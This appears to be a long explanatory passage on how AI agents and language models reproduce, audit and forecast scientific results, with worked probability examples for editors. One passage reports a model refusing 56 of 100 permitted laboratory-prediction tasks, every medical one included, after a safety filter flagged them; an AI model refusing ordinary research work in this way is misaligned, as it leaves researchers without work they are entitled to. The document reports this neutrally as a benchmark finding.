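An academic audit of a different conference found similar gaps without re-running whole papers. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent called AuditOwl compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. The agent retrieved the code for 87 papers, but it found code behind every result it traced for only 8% of the sample. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or differences between the method in the paper and the one in the code.

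Eleven researchers examined 120 of AuditOwl's findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, or 10% if trivial findings are counted too. Models that flag mathematical errors by reading alone are wrong much more often. A finding that cites a line of code and a sentence in the paper is easy to check, and AuditOwl backed about half of its findings with a small test that it wrote and ran. These figures don't measure how many discrepancies it missed.

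### The open challenge

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the research platform alphaXiv tried the same thing with volunteers. Their challenge, described in Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Participants used coding agents on papers accepted by ICML and published logbooks of what the agents ran and found. An automated judge then gave a verdict on each claim.

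Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers and every claim in 12% (266 papers). It found at least one claim false or contested in 23%. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because material was missing or the test was too small.

For 242 papers, independent teams checked the same paper and reached conflicting results, so at least some of these conflicts must come from how the agents did the work. The share of papers with a conflict would be higher if every paper had received more than one attempt. Some supposed falsifications also turned out to be wrong on review.

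The scoring explains part of this. Hugging Face gave two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim, and one for a "toy" reproduction on a reduced scale. Equal credit for falsification was sensible because participants would otherwise have had a reason to report only successes. But the total also rewarded quantity. According to a recount of the leaderboard, posted in reply to the runner-up, ProCreations, the top entrant filed 363 logbooks in 19 days. That is about 19 a day, too many for one person to examine closely. The organisers said they would check the winners' work themselves.

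Some of the small experiments barely tested the paper's claim. One paper claimed that a system for recommending AI agents also worked on a marketplace it had never seen. Ighomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested this by giving a model five mathematics problems. The model solved four, and the result was recorded in the logbook as "directionally consistent" with the claim. The test was labelled toy-scale, but the model would have done just as well on those problems if the paper's claim had been false.

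The rules also let participants replace the paper's language model with an open one of a similar class and still count the result as a full reproduction. This saved money, and a success with a different model is some evidence that the finding is general. A failure could mean either that the original result was wrong or that it depended on the original model.

Still, the challenge revealed real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness and code that trained a model towards a different goal from the one in the paper's equations. Authors had confirmed several of the findings and begun corrections by the time Abid wrote.

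### Agents and human reproducers

People often fail to reproduce published results too. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. Starting from the authors' final dataset, the teams fully reproduced 58.2% of the articles, and 9.0% failed completely. Starting from the raw data, they fully reproduced 28.4%, and 37.3% failed.

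The difference comes from the work before the final analysis, such as cleaning the data, excluding participants and constructing variables. Authors often describe this work poorly or leave out the code for it. Anyone reporting an agent's score therefore has to specify which data the agent started from, since the same articles look twice as reproducible when the re-run starts from the final dataset.

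Agents now do well when the starting point is favourable. K-Dense cites a 2026 test by Alizadeh and colleagues in which Claude Code reproduced 93% of individual analyses in social science papers and 78% of whole papers. The figure for whole papers is lower because a paper counts only if every analysis in it is reproduced. If a paper has four independent analyses that each succeed 93% of the time, all four succeed about 75% of the time. Earlier agents rarely exceeded 35% to 40% on similar work.

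Claude Code's 78% and the psychology teams' 58.2% don't show that Claude Code is better. It was tested only on papers whose files were already known to run, so the agent was responsible for nearly every failure. The human teams had no guarantee that the files they were given would run.

The Institute for Replication, which organised the psychology project, has also compared teams working with and without AI. It randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which worked without AI, with help from ChatGPT, or by leaving nearly everything to ChatGPT. The first two groups reproduced results about equally often, and both did far better than the third. But the comparison took place in 2024, before agents like Claude Code were available, and repeating it with current agents could easily give different results.

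The largest test so far is in economics, where many journals require authors to submit a replication package containing their code and data. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) ran a model on 4,452 packages from five journals. The model flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendices for 3,460 of them (78%). Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

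One discrepancy is enough to put an article on the list, even a rounding difference in an appendix table, so the 78% figure does not mean that 78% of economics papers are wrong. An article with 200 printed numbers, each with a 1% chance of a harmless mismatch, would have an 87% chance of being listed. To judge the literature from these flags, we would need to know how many of the discrepancies change a conclusion.

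### Rebuilding a study from its description

When authors share no code, an agent has to write its own from the paper. This is much harder, and it tests instead whether the paper's description is complete enough for someone else to follow. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* describes the best-known early benchmark, PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate 20 ICML papers from scratch and are graded on 8,316 separate tasks. When OpenAI introduced it in 2025, the best agent scored 21%.

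Newer tests of the same kind remain difficult. Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) presents 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, an agent must recreate a figure without seeing the original, within limits on time and computing. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both had much room to improve. Inherent's agent, Faraday, did better despite being a fairly small model, because the company had trained it on such tasks. Faraday also had less trouble with recent research than the other agents did, so their success on older papers may be due partly to information about those papers in their training data.

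黄 (October 2026) reported in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* that ten models all did badly on another test, PaperBenchX. Agents that can reliably run working code are therefore still poor at recreating a study from its text, and an editor learns very little about the paper from a failed attempt. A successful attempt is stronger evidence than an ordinary re-run, because new code is unlikely to repeat a bug in the original code.

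### What a matching result proves

When the output matches, the agent has verified that this code, run on this data, gives the published number. That rules out typing errors, numbers copied from an old draft, and tables that no code ever produced, provided the code computes the number. The agent has to check that it does, because if the authors typed results into the code by hand, a fault that The 20% Statistician also lists, the program will print the expected number whatever the data contain.

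A match also doesn't show that the data are real. A correct program would have calculated the same averages every time from the ivermectin spreadsheet with repeating blocks. Someone who invents data can share them along with flawless code and get a perfect score for reproducibility. An agent could look for such blocks, as Carlisle did, but somebody would have to ask for that separate check.

The analysis can also be unsuitable even if the code runs perfectly. Abid reports that padding, the filler that programs add to make texts equal in length, distorted one paper's evaluation. Re-running the evaluation would have reproduced the distortion. Similarly, when the code trains a model towards a different goal from the one in the paper, the numbers can match even if the paper's explanation of why the method works is wrong. To find such errors, the agent has to read the code and compare it with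 the paper.

The workflow built by Schwartz and colleagues also tests how sensitive results are to small changes in the analysis. If a result disappears when the researcher drops one control variable or moves a cut-off by a year, it is fragile, even if the original code reproduces it exactly. But a result can hold up under every such change and still depend on a flaw that all versions of the analysis share.

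Finally, reproducing a published score doesn't show that the finding would recur. Suppose a method's score varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the authors tried 20 seeds and published the best score. On average, that score will be about 0.9 points above the method's typical result. An agent that uses the published seed will reproduce the inflated score exactly, while one that uses new seeds will probably get a lower score and reveal the inflation.

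Much computational research allows this stronger check, because producing fresh evidence takes only computing time, for new random seeds or longer runs. Some claims in the ICML challenge held in short experiments, and counterexamples appeared only in longer runs. An agent working from the authors' files can't do the same for a study of patients or mice, because fresh evidence would have to come from new patients or mice.

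## Judging an experimental result that cannot be re-run

When a paper reports that a drug shrank tumours in mice, a model can't repeat the experiment, so it can judge the finding itself only by how plausible it is. Researchers have measured how accurate such judgements are, mostly by having models predict results they had not seen. The better models beat chance, and on some tests they also beat specialists. How much that helps a reader depends on how far the reader can trust these studies.

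### What a positive result is worth

Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 (10%) are true. Each study has an 80% chance of giving a positive result if its hypothesis is true (its power) and a 5% chance if its hypothesis is false (its false-positive rate). On average, the studies produce 80 positive results for true hypotheses and 45 for false ones. A positive result therefore raises the chance that a hypothesis is true from 10% to 80 in 125, or 64%.

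Now suppose that one study in five is compromised and comes out positive whether or not its hypothesis is true, perhaps because somebody invented the data or kept trying analyses until one worked. The 800 sound studies give 64 positive results for true hypotheses and 36 for false ones. The 200 compromised studies all come out positive, though only 20 of their hypotheses are true. Of the 300 positive results, 84 are right, so a positive result has a 28% chance of being right.

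A reader who knew which studies were compromised could ignore them and go back to 64% for the rest. But a reader can seldom identify them from the text, as Carlisle's experience at *Anaesthesia* suggests.

The result also depends heavily on the prior, the probability that the hypothesis was true before anybody ran the study:

| Prior | After a positive result, if all studies are sound | After a positive result, if one study in five is compromised |
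|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 3% |
| 10% | 64% | 28% |
| 30% | 87% | 60% |
| 50% | 94% | 78% |

A positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 16 when every study is sound, but by only 3.5 when one in five is compromised. The conclusion therefore depends more on the prior when the studies are less trustworthy. A model that could estimate the prior well for each new hypothesis would be useful even without access to the data.

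### Picking the less surprising abstract

The best-known early test is BrainBench, which Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) described in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and changed the results, leaving the background and methods alone. They might change "decreases" to "increases" or swap the roles of two brain regions, but the abstract had to stay coherent. Models and neuroscientists then had to pick the real abstract from each pair. The main test had 200 pairs.

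The models did not answer in words. Luo and colleagues calculated each version's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. For a text of *t* tokens, the formula is:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/*t*) × Σ log *p*(token | all earlier tokens) ]

*p* is the probability the model gives to each token after processing the ones before it. Suppose a sentence has four tokens and the model gives each of the first three a probability of 1/4. For the fourth, it gives "increases" a probability of 1/2 and "decreases" a probability of 1/8. The sentence's perplexity is then 3.4 with "increases" and 4.8 with "decreases". The model's choice is "increases" because that version has the lower perplexity.

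The models averaged 81.4% accuracy, and the 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. The human score rose to 66.2% when only answers from people in the top fifth for self-reported expertise on an item were counted. The models were also right more often when the two perplexities were further apart, so the gap worked as a measure of confidence.

One obvious explanation is that the models had already seen the real abstracts. To test this, Luo and colleagues compared each abstract's perplexity with how far zlib, a compression program, could shrink it. If a passage is hard to compress but has very low perplexity, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

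That test is weaker than it sounds. For some models, Luo and colleagues knew which articles were in the training data, and the ratios for those articles largely overlapped with the ratios for articles outside it. The method can apparently detect a speech that appears many times in the training data but not a paper that appears once. A better check was to train a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out the test abstracts and all preprints. That model also beat the human experts.

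So memorisation probably doesn't explain the scores, but it is less clear what does. The models did much worse when they received only the altered sentences, so they must have been using the background and methods. They may have learned which methods lead to which results, or the background may have revealed the results, since authors write it after they know the results and often lead up to them. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at the test, which suggests that a high score doesn't require reading an abstract as a scientist would.

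A referee's task is also different, because referees don't get two versions with a guarantee that one is true. A rule that always picks the less surprising text will be wrong whenever the true version is more surprising.

### Predicting results that nobody has shown the model

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task. A model reads descriptions of two competing research ideas, with the results removed, and predicts which idea did better in published experiments. The ideas might be two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training. Each test pair includes at least one idea published after the knowledge cutoff of the paper's main model, GPT-4.1.

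GPT-4.1 got 51.9% right, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. But they presented each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that answered at random each time would have scored 25%. The untuned model may therefore have been better at the task than its score suggests. It reached 77% after training on 6,000 earlier pairs and with retrieval of older papers.

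On 45 difficult pairs about language processing, the trained system got 64.4% right, while panels of five specialists, deciding by majority vote, got 48.9%. The gap is only seven pairs, and taking the best specialist on each topic after the fact would have raised the specialists' score to 60.0%. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs involving ideas that had never appeared online, and it got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 12.

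Later work supports the idea that experience with past experiments matters more than general ability. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained for this task match or beat leading general-purpose models. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on records of more than 2,600 AI experiments. Giving models knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting improved the correlation between their predicted and actual rankings by 0.27, and could help more than switching models. Collins and Thorne would expect experience to matter, but in this study the researchers could write it down and give it to a model.

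Models predict results less accurately in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of physics, biology and chemistry experiments published after March 2025. Some are multiple choice, some require a number within a set range, and others require an explanation. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts working in their own subfields scored about 20%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would earn roughly 10%.

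The experts had one large advantage over the models in that they could tell which of their predictions to trust. Their predictions were right about 5% of the time on questions they judged impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on questions they judged very feasible to answer without it. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however feasible they rated the question.

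The models did better on questions that the experts rated as predictable. So an editor could ask a specialist whether the result can be predicted from known principles, and give weight to a model's opinion only if the specialist says yes. Answering that question takes the specialist a minute and doesn't require a full review.

The newest test, reported in *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers current models. In each task, agents ranked the conditions in a laboratory experiment by measured outcome, for example 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product each yielded. One hundred tasks came from papers published between January 2025 and August 2026, and another 16 came from unpublished experiments. The agents had up to eight hours and could run simulations and search the web, though not for the source study's results.

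The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for random ones. If an agent ranks five compounds but swaps the first with the third and the fourth with the fifth, it scores 0.5. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average on the published tasks, 0.478 after an adjustment for the tasks it skipped. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.431 at its medium setting. In a typical run, an agent put 64% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

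Twelve of the 13 agent set-ups also beat chance on the unpublished experiments, whose answers they could not have remembered or looked up. This is fairly strong evidence that a model trained on old text has some basis for judging new results. But accuracy varied widely with the quantity measured. Every set-up scored at least 0.89 when ranking electrolytes by how well they conduct, but none scored above 0.07 when ranking the same electrolytes by the range of voltage they withstand, and the worst scored −0.55. Someone asking about a new material would not know in advance whether the agents could judge the property in question.

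More computing made no detectable difference. GPT-6 Astra did no better at its highest setting than at medium, although it typically ran nearly five times as long. The agents' rankings correlated more with each other (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). Tu and colleagues attribute this to shared assumptions, for example that an outcome will rise steadily with some property of the material. If three models all rate a result implausible, they may share a wrong assumption, so their agreement adds little evidence.

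These scores may understate what the agents can do on ordinary experiments, because Tu and colleagues chose most of the published tasks partly for difficulty, which they judged mainly by how GPT-6 Astra did in a pilot. There was no human comparison. Opus 5.5 also refused 56 of the 100 published tasks, including every one in medicine, because its provider's safety filter flagged them as a biological risk. Such refusals may be less of a problem in refereeing, since Opus 5.5 did not have this trouble on the test with clinical-trial manuscripts, where it scored highest.

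### Judging whether a claim is feasible

A referee is given a claim to judge, so they don't have to predict the result from nothing. In *Matter-of-Fact*, Jansen, Hassan and Wang (2025) tested language models on this task with 8,400 claims about superconductors, semiconductors, batteries and aerospace materials. A model used recent papers to write the claims in matched pairs, one true and one false. Other models then labeled each claim as true or false. When they searched the literature, they could retrieve only papers older than the one the claim came from.

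No set-up was more than 72% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The best one, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right on 78% of qualitative claims and 63% of quantitative ones. The lower accuracy on quantitative claims is unfortunate because a paper's new contribution is often a number.

Retrieving older papers made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more sceptical but no better at telling true claims from false ones. Without retrieval, it accepted 87% of the true claims and rejected 56% of the false ones. With retrieval, it accepted 64% of the true claims and rejected 77% of the false ones. Its overall accuracy went from 72% to 71%.

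When Jansen and colleagues gave the models the source paper, OpenAI's o4-mini got 96% right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 100%, though on a smaller sample. A materials scientist doing the same task got 93% on the first attempt. These excellent scores show that a model can tell whether a claim agrees with a paper, which is a different task from judging whether the paper's results are true. If the measurements had been invented, the models would have accepted the results just as reliably.

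The US military research agency DARPA is funding a more ambitious version of this work through its Scientific Feasibility (SciFy) programme, which aims to split claims about new technology into parts that software can check separately. False claims can mislead governments, and DARPA's *Scientific Feasibility* notes that checking them often takes deep expertise and independent testing. Scientific American's *DARPA’s AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* gives the example of a claim that raised fears about China's quantum computing and code-breaking. The Georgia Tech Research Institute built one of the programme's systems, FARSCAPE.

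*SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's first public test, and one of its examples shows how the splitting works. The claim is that an alloy of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum conducts electricity without resistance at temperatures up to 5.18 kelvin. A specialist judged this extremely unlikely. Iron, cobalt and nickel can make up as much as 80% of the alloy and are magnetic at that temperature, and magnetism tends to break up the electron pairs that ordinary superconductivity depends on. A reader can check each of these statements against established physics.

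The test has 197 such claims, which ten specialists wrote from scratch so that they would not be in any model's training data. Pairs of specialists at first agreed only moderately on how feasible the claims were (a weighted kappa of 0.56), but agreed more after the writers clarified the disputed ones (0.74). Without web search, OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 improved with each generation but stayed below the experts' level of agreement. Newer models may well have closed the gap.

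Even a perfect score would show only that a system agrees with the specialists, because the correct answers are their opinions. Nobody had to make the alloy to give those answers. If a laboratory made it and found that it was a superconductor, a system that agreed with the specialists on everything would still reject the paper.

Costello and colleagues also found that feasible new claims were much harder to write than infeasible ones. The feasible claims tended either to be obviously feasible or to need experimental evidence before the specialists could agree on them. Claims that need an experiment make poor test questions, but they are the sort that editors most want help with.

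### How far to trust a stated probability

A reader needs a probability, not just a verdict, to use the table of priors above. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can supply one. A typical hypothesis was that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The model received up to 16 results from related experiments and had to state the probability that the hypothesis was true.

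Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were fairly good at ranking hypotheses. Given one true and one false hypothesis, they would rate the true one higher about three times in four. But their probabilities were no more accurate than answering 50% every time. Igoe and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A model that gives a true hypothesis 10% scores 0.81 on it. Half the hypotheses were true, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

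The models' probabilities were too low on average. This may partly be reasonable caution, since Igoe and colleagues had to adjust the set of hypotheses artificially so that half were true. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their probabilities somewhat but made their rankings worse.

The models also changed their estimates more than the results justified. In the worked example, a reader would make this mistake by multiplying the odds by 16 after a positive result that justified multiplying them by only 3.5.

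Training on past outcomes helped a great deal. A modest open model trained this way reached a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked pairs correctly 82% of the time. When Igoe and colleagues left one type of experiment out of the training, the model's probabilities for that type stayed on a sensible scale, but it lost much of its ability to rank the hypotheses. A journal would probably need outcome data from each field where it wanted to use such a model.

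Other researchers have found models too generous instead. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), more than 5,000 scientists rated hypotheses that models had generated from open questions in the scientists' own papers. The scientists gave weak hypotheses low scores, while three AI judges, all from 2025, rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. The correlation between the judges' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores barely helped.

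The scientists' ratings are opinions too, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the models were wrong. But a model that gives almost every hypothesis the same rating can't help anyone choose between them. The models' judgments were too sceptical in one study and too generous in the other, so a user can't correct for the bias by always adding or always subtracting points. The studies used different tasks and models, so any correction would have to come from testing the particular model on the particular question.

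### Predicting replication

Forecasts of replication come closer to what a reader of a published paper wants to know. In the large programme on social and behavioural science, about half of the papers replicated, so guessing would be right about half the time. The Center for Open Science reports that two methods of collecting human predictions were right 76% and 78% of the time, by each method's best measure. None of the three automated methods was consistently effective.

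Brian Nosek, one of the programme's leaders, said that AI was not nearly as effective as the team had expected, according to the University of Virginia's *UVA-Led Global Research Team Aims to Understand What Makes Research Findings Credible*. Andrew Tyner, who worked on the replications, told the *New York Times* that the AI predictions were "still not that impressive" (Zimmer, 2026). However, the three methods were purpose-built machine-learning systems, and today's language models could do better.

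Results from an open contest are slightly more hopeful. Teams submitted a probability of replication for each claim, and the organisers scored them against completed replications. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, none of the ten teams in the first round beat the 0.25 Brier score from always answering 50%. In the second round, the best model from each of 15 teams beat that score. Choosing each team's best model after seeing the results overstates the teams' performance, so the true improvement was probably smaller.

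The accuracy of a forecast also depends on what counts as a replication. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied 13 criteria to the same studies and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A forecaster who expects the effect to reappear at half its original size could be right by one criterion and wrong by another. DIW Berlin's *Study on the Replicability of Social Science Research* (2026) reports replication rates from roughly 43% to 63% across disciplines, so knowing the field helps only a little.

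In social science, a model can also play the participants. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) describes doing this for 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project. If the simulated participants don't show the original effect, researchers can put that study forward for a replication with people. But several of these experiments are famous, and a model may have read about both the original result and the replication. With a new experiment, the model lacks that prior knowledge, and the result depends on how closely its answers resemble human ones.

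Replication forecasts also can't show whether a study took place. If somebody invented data for an effect that happens to be real, a good forecaster would correctly predict that the finding will replicate, even though the paper is fraudulent.

### True surprises and invented data

The findings readers most want checked are often surprising, and plausibility judgements are least reliable for surprising findings. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, used five open models to measure the perplexity of more than two million papers published soon after the models' training cutoffs. Perplexity was higher on average for papers on year-end lists of scientific breakthroughs and for papers that a panel of scientists called surprising.

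Papers with the highest perplexity were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work. Perplexity therefore seems to measure surprise quite well, but it doesn't separate good surprises from bad ones. A journal that treated high perplexity as a warning sign would delay a disproportionate number of breakthroughs.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes CUSP, a test built from 4,760 scientific advances from 2024 to early 2026. Models had to predict whether each advance, or an altered version of it, would happen by a given date. None of the six models got more than 52.6% right, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57.0%.

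One question was whether, by December 2025, researchers would show that a new type of opioid drug strengthens pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without further effects on breathing or the heart. They did, but GPT-5.4 had answered no, reasoning that such a novel and narrow finding had a low base rate. It answered yes to an altered version of the question in which the drug did not strengthen the pain relief.

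GPT-5.4's reasoning was sensible for forecasting, because most specific predictions about future papers fail. A referee would be wrong to reason the same way, because the referee already knows that somebody has reported the finding and needs to ask how likely that report would be if the finding were false. The near-chance scores on CUSP are therefore only indirect evidence about refereeing. But a model that judges reported findings as if it were forecasting them will reject findings because they are specific and new.

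In the worked example, 84 of the 300 positive results were true and 216 were false. Suppose a model's plausibility verdicts are right 75% of the time for true and false findings alike, which is roughly the accuracy that most of the tests above suggest. If an editor keeps only the findings that the model judges plausible, 63 true ones and 54 false ones remain, and the share that is true rises from 28% to 54%.

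But the editor has also thrown out 21 true findings, a quarter of all the true ones. The model rejected them because they looked unlikely, so they are not a random sample. Any discovery that began with what Felin and Holweg call a data-belief asymmetry would be at particular risk.

The editor could instead tell the model to ignore how surprising the claim is and judge only whether the paper is consistent, complete and well analysed. The model would then not reject true results for being surprising, but it would also pass any carefully fabricated study. Somebody who invents data can choose a believable effect size, describe proper methods and make every table add up, leaving no error in the text for the model to find. The easiest invented result to publish may be an expected one, which would also pass a plausibility check.

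Adjusting the balance between these two approaches mostly exchanges one kind of error for the other, as retrieval did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Human experts face the same trade-off, and their scores give no evidence that they avoid it. They did worse than the best models on BrainBench and on the AI research ideas, and about the same on *SciPredict*. They were better at recognising when only an experiment could settle a question, and probably at predicting replication.

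New evidence helps more than closer scrutiny of existing data. If someone examined the raw data behind all 300 positive results and caught half of the compromised studies, without wrongly flagging any sound ones, the share of true findings among the remaining results would rise from 28% to 37%. Catching nine in ten would raise it to 55%. One successful replication by a laboratory known to be sound would raise the chance that a given finding is true from 28% to 86%.

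A surprising claim needs more replication. If its prior probability is 1%, the chance that it is true rises to 3% after the original positive result, 36% after one sound replication, and 90% after a second.

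## Deciding what a flag or a clean report is worth

The value of a positive experimental result depends on how likely the hypothesis was beforehand. In the same way, the value of a model's flag depends on how common errors are. Suppose an editor has 100 papers, 20 of which contain a serious error. A model flags 70% of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 15% of the sound ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
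|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound papers | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| All papers | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Of the 26 flagged papers, 14 (54%) are flawed, compared with 6 of the 74 unflagged ones (8%). If only 5 of the 100 papers had a serious error, then with the same model about 20% of flagged papers and 2% of unflagged ones would be flawed. Few editors know how common serious errors are in their submissions, but they could get a rough estimate by having specialists check a few dozen papers chosen at random.

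The calculation is quicker in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a paper is flawed by 0.70/0.15, or about 4.7. A clean report divides them by 0.85/0.30, or about 2.8. Reducing false alarms is the best way to make flags more trustworthy. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise the probability that a flagged paper is flawed from 54% to 70%, while raising recall from 70% to 85% would raise it only to 59%. Recall matters more for clean reports, where the same increase would cut the probability that a paper is flawed from 8% to 4%.

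A flag is informative only if the model flags some papers and not others. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026), four models reviewed 200 articles already published in journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for all 200, and another did so for only 17.5%. Some of these recommendations may have been right, since published articles can have serious faults. But the models also missed many flaws, finding between 17.0% and 60.5% of those planted in the same articles.

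### What a clean report covers

The 8% figure covers only the kinds of error used to measure the model's recall. Suppose all 20 serious errors are visible in the manuscripts, and 10 of the other 80 papers rest on invented data that can't be detected from the text. The model flags these 10 at the same 15% rate as sound papers, so on average 8.5 of them get a clean report. That makes 14.5 of the 74 unflagged papers unreliable, or about 20%.

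The clean report does not lower the risk of invented data, which was 10% before the check and is 11% among the unflagged papers. The risk rises slightly because the model flagged 26% of all the papers but only 15% of those with invented data.

Omissions cause a milder form of the same problem. Litvak ran the altered psychology papers through several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. All of them missed the same seven of the 100 planted errors, each of which was a piece of information he had deleted. As with reporting checklists, an editor can partly get round this by asking the model to quote the sentence that reports each essential item.

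If the report lists what the model examined, the editor may learn that the model recomputed every table but had no access to the raw data. The editor can then ask the authors for it.

### Asking for evidence with each flag

A flag takes much less work to confirm if the model supplies something that a person can check. What to ask for depends on the kind of flag:

| The flag | What to ask the model for | Who can confirm it |
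|---|---|---|
| A theorem is false | A counterexample | Anyone who understands the definitions |
| A number is wrong | The calculation, as code, with the printed inputs | Anyone who can run the code |
| A source doesn't support a sentence | The relevant passage from the source | Anyone who can open the source |
| The code differs from the described method | The line of code and the sentence in the paper | A programmer |
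| A control is missing | Another explanation that the results don't rule out | A specialist in the method |
| The data look wrong | The suspicious pattern and where it occurs | Someone with the raw data |

Suppose the editor ignores any flag without such evidence, and this removes 8 of the 12 false alarms but also 2 of the 14 correct flags. Then 12 of the remaining 16 flagged papers are flawed, or 75% instead of 54%. Among the other papers, the share that are flawed rises only from 8% to 10%. A flag without evidence may still be right, so the editor can send it to the authors as a question.

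Authors are often the quickest to confirm a flag, as in the pilot that ICML ran before its 2026 submission deadline. But once a paper is under review, they have a reason to explain the flag away, so an editor should ask them for the corrected calculation or the missing data as well as a reply.

Somebody also has to decide how much a confirmed error matters. Human checkers in *To Err Is Human* confirmed 263 of the model's flags and considered 86 of those errors substantive. The model marked 76 as substantive, including 62 of those 86. A reader who looked only at the errors the model marked as substantive would have missed the other 24.

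Another model can help sort the flags. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) audited 20 current models on papers submitted to ICLR 2027. For 30 of the papers, two versions of Claude Opus listed weaknesses, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked them against the text. It judged that the paper supported 83% of one version's points and contradicted 5%. For the other version, the figures were 87% and 8%. Setting the contradicted points aside would save a little time, but the sorting model can make mistakes too.

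### Running the same model several times

A model's answers vary from run to run, so asking again can reveal errors that it missed. Suppose the editor runs the model three times, and each run's mistakes are independent of the others'. The outcome depends on how many runs must flag a paper before the editor counts it as flagged:

| Runs that must flag the paper | Flawed papers flagged (of 20) | Sound papers flagged (of 80) | Flawed share of flagged papers | Flawed share of unflagged papers |
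|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 14 | 12 | 54% | 8% |
| Any of three | 19.5 | 30.9 | 39% | 1% |
| At least two of three | 15.7 | 4.9 | 76% | 5% |
| All three | 6.9 | 0.3 | 96% | 14% |

Counting every flag catches nearly all the flawed papers, but most of the flagged papers are sound. The same thing happens with the flags within one paper. The paper has a limited number of real errors, and later runs mostly find the same ones again, but each run can add new mistaken objections.

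Requiring two runs to agree removes many one-off mistakes, and in the table it improves both kinds of report. The improvement is smaller in practice because real runs are not independent. On the SPOT papers, four runs of o3 found 37.8% of the errors, whereas four independent runs would have found 56%. A model that lacks the knowledge to recognise an error will probably miss it in every run, and one that doesn't know a field's conventions may raise the same mistaken objection each time. The results of three real runs therefore lie between the first row of the table and the others.

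*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) measured this tradeoff in a related task, detecting text written by AI. The study combined 23 detectors, each set to flag about 1% of human-written abstracts, and together they flagged 11.9%. Making the whole set stricter lowered that rate to 1.1%, but raised the share of one AI model's texts that the detectors missed from 1.4% to 16.4%.

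Averaging scores over several runs is different from pooling flags. It reduces random variation but does not correct a model that always scores papers too high. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's verdicts agreed with the correct ones hardly better than chance (a kappa of about 0.05), however many runs were averaged. Moving the cut-off so that the model rejected a realistic share of papers raised kappa to 0.29 with a single run.

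### Using several models

Different models miss different errors, so a second model usually adds more than a second run of the first. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71 of the 100 errors and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. He did not count false alarms, so nobody knows how many a reader would have had to check to find those 93.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares the two options using 150 known errors. Two reviews by the same model found 64 errors, and one review from each of two models found 85 (57%). Part of the improvement came from the second model being better, since it found 64 errors (43%) by itself. The first model found 37% by itself, so the pair would have found about 64% if their reviews had been independent, more than they actually found.

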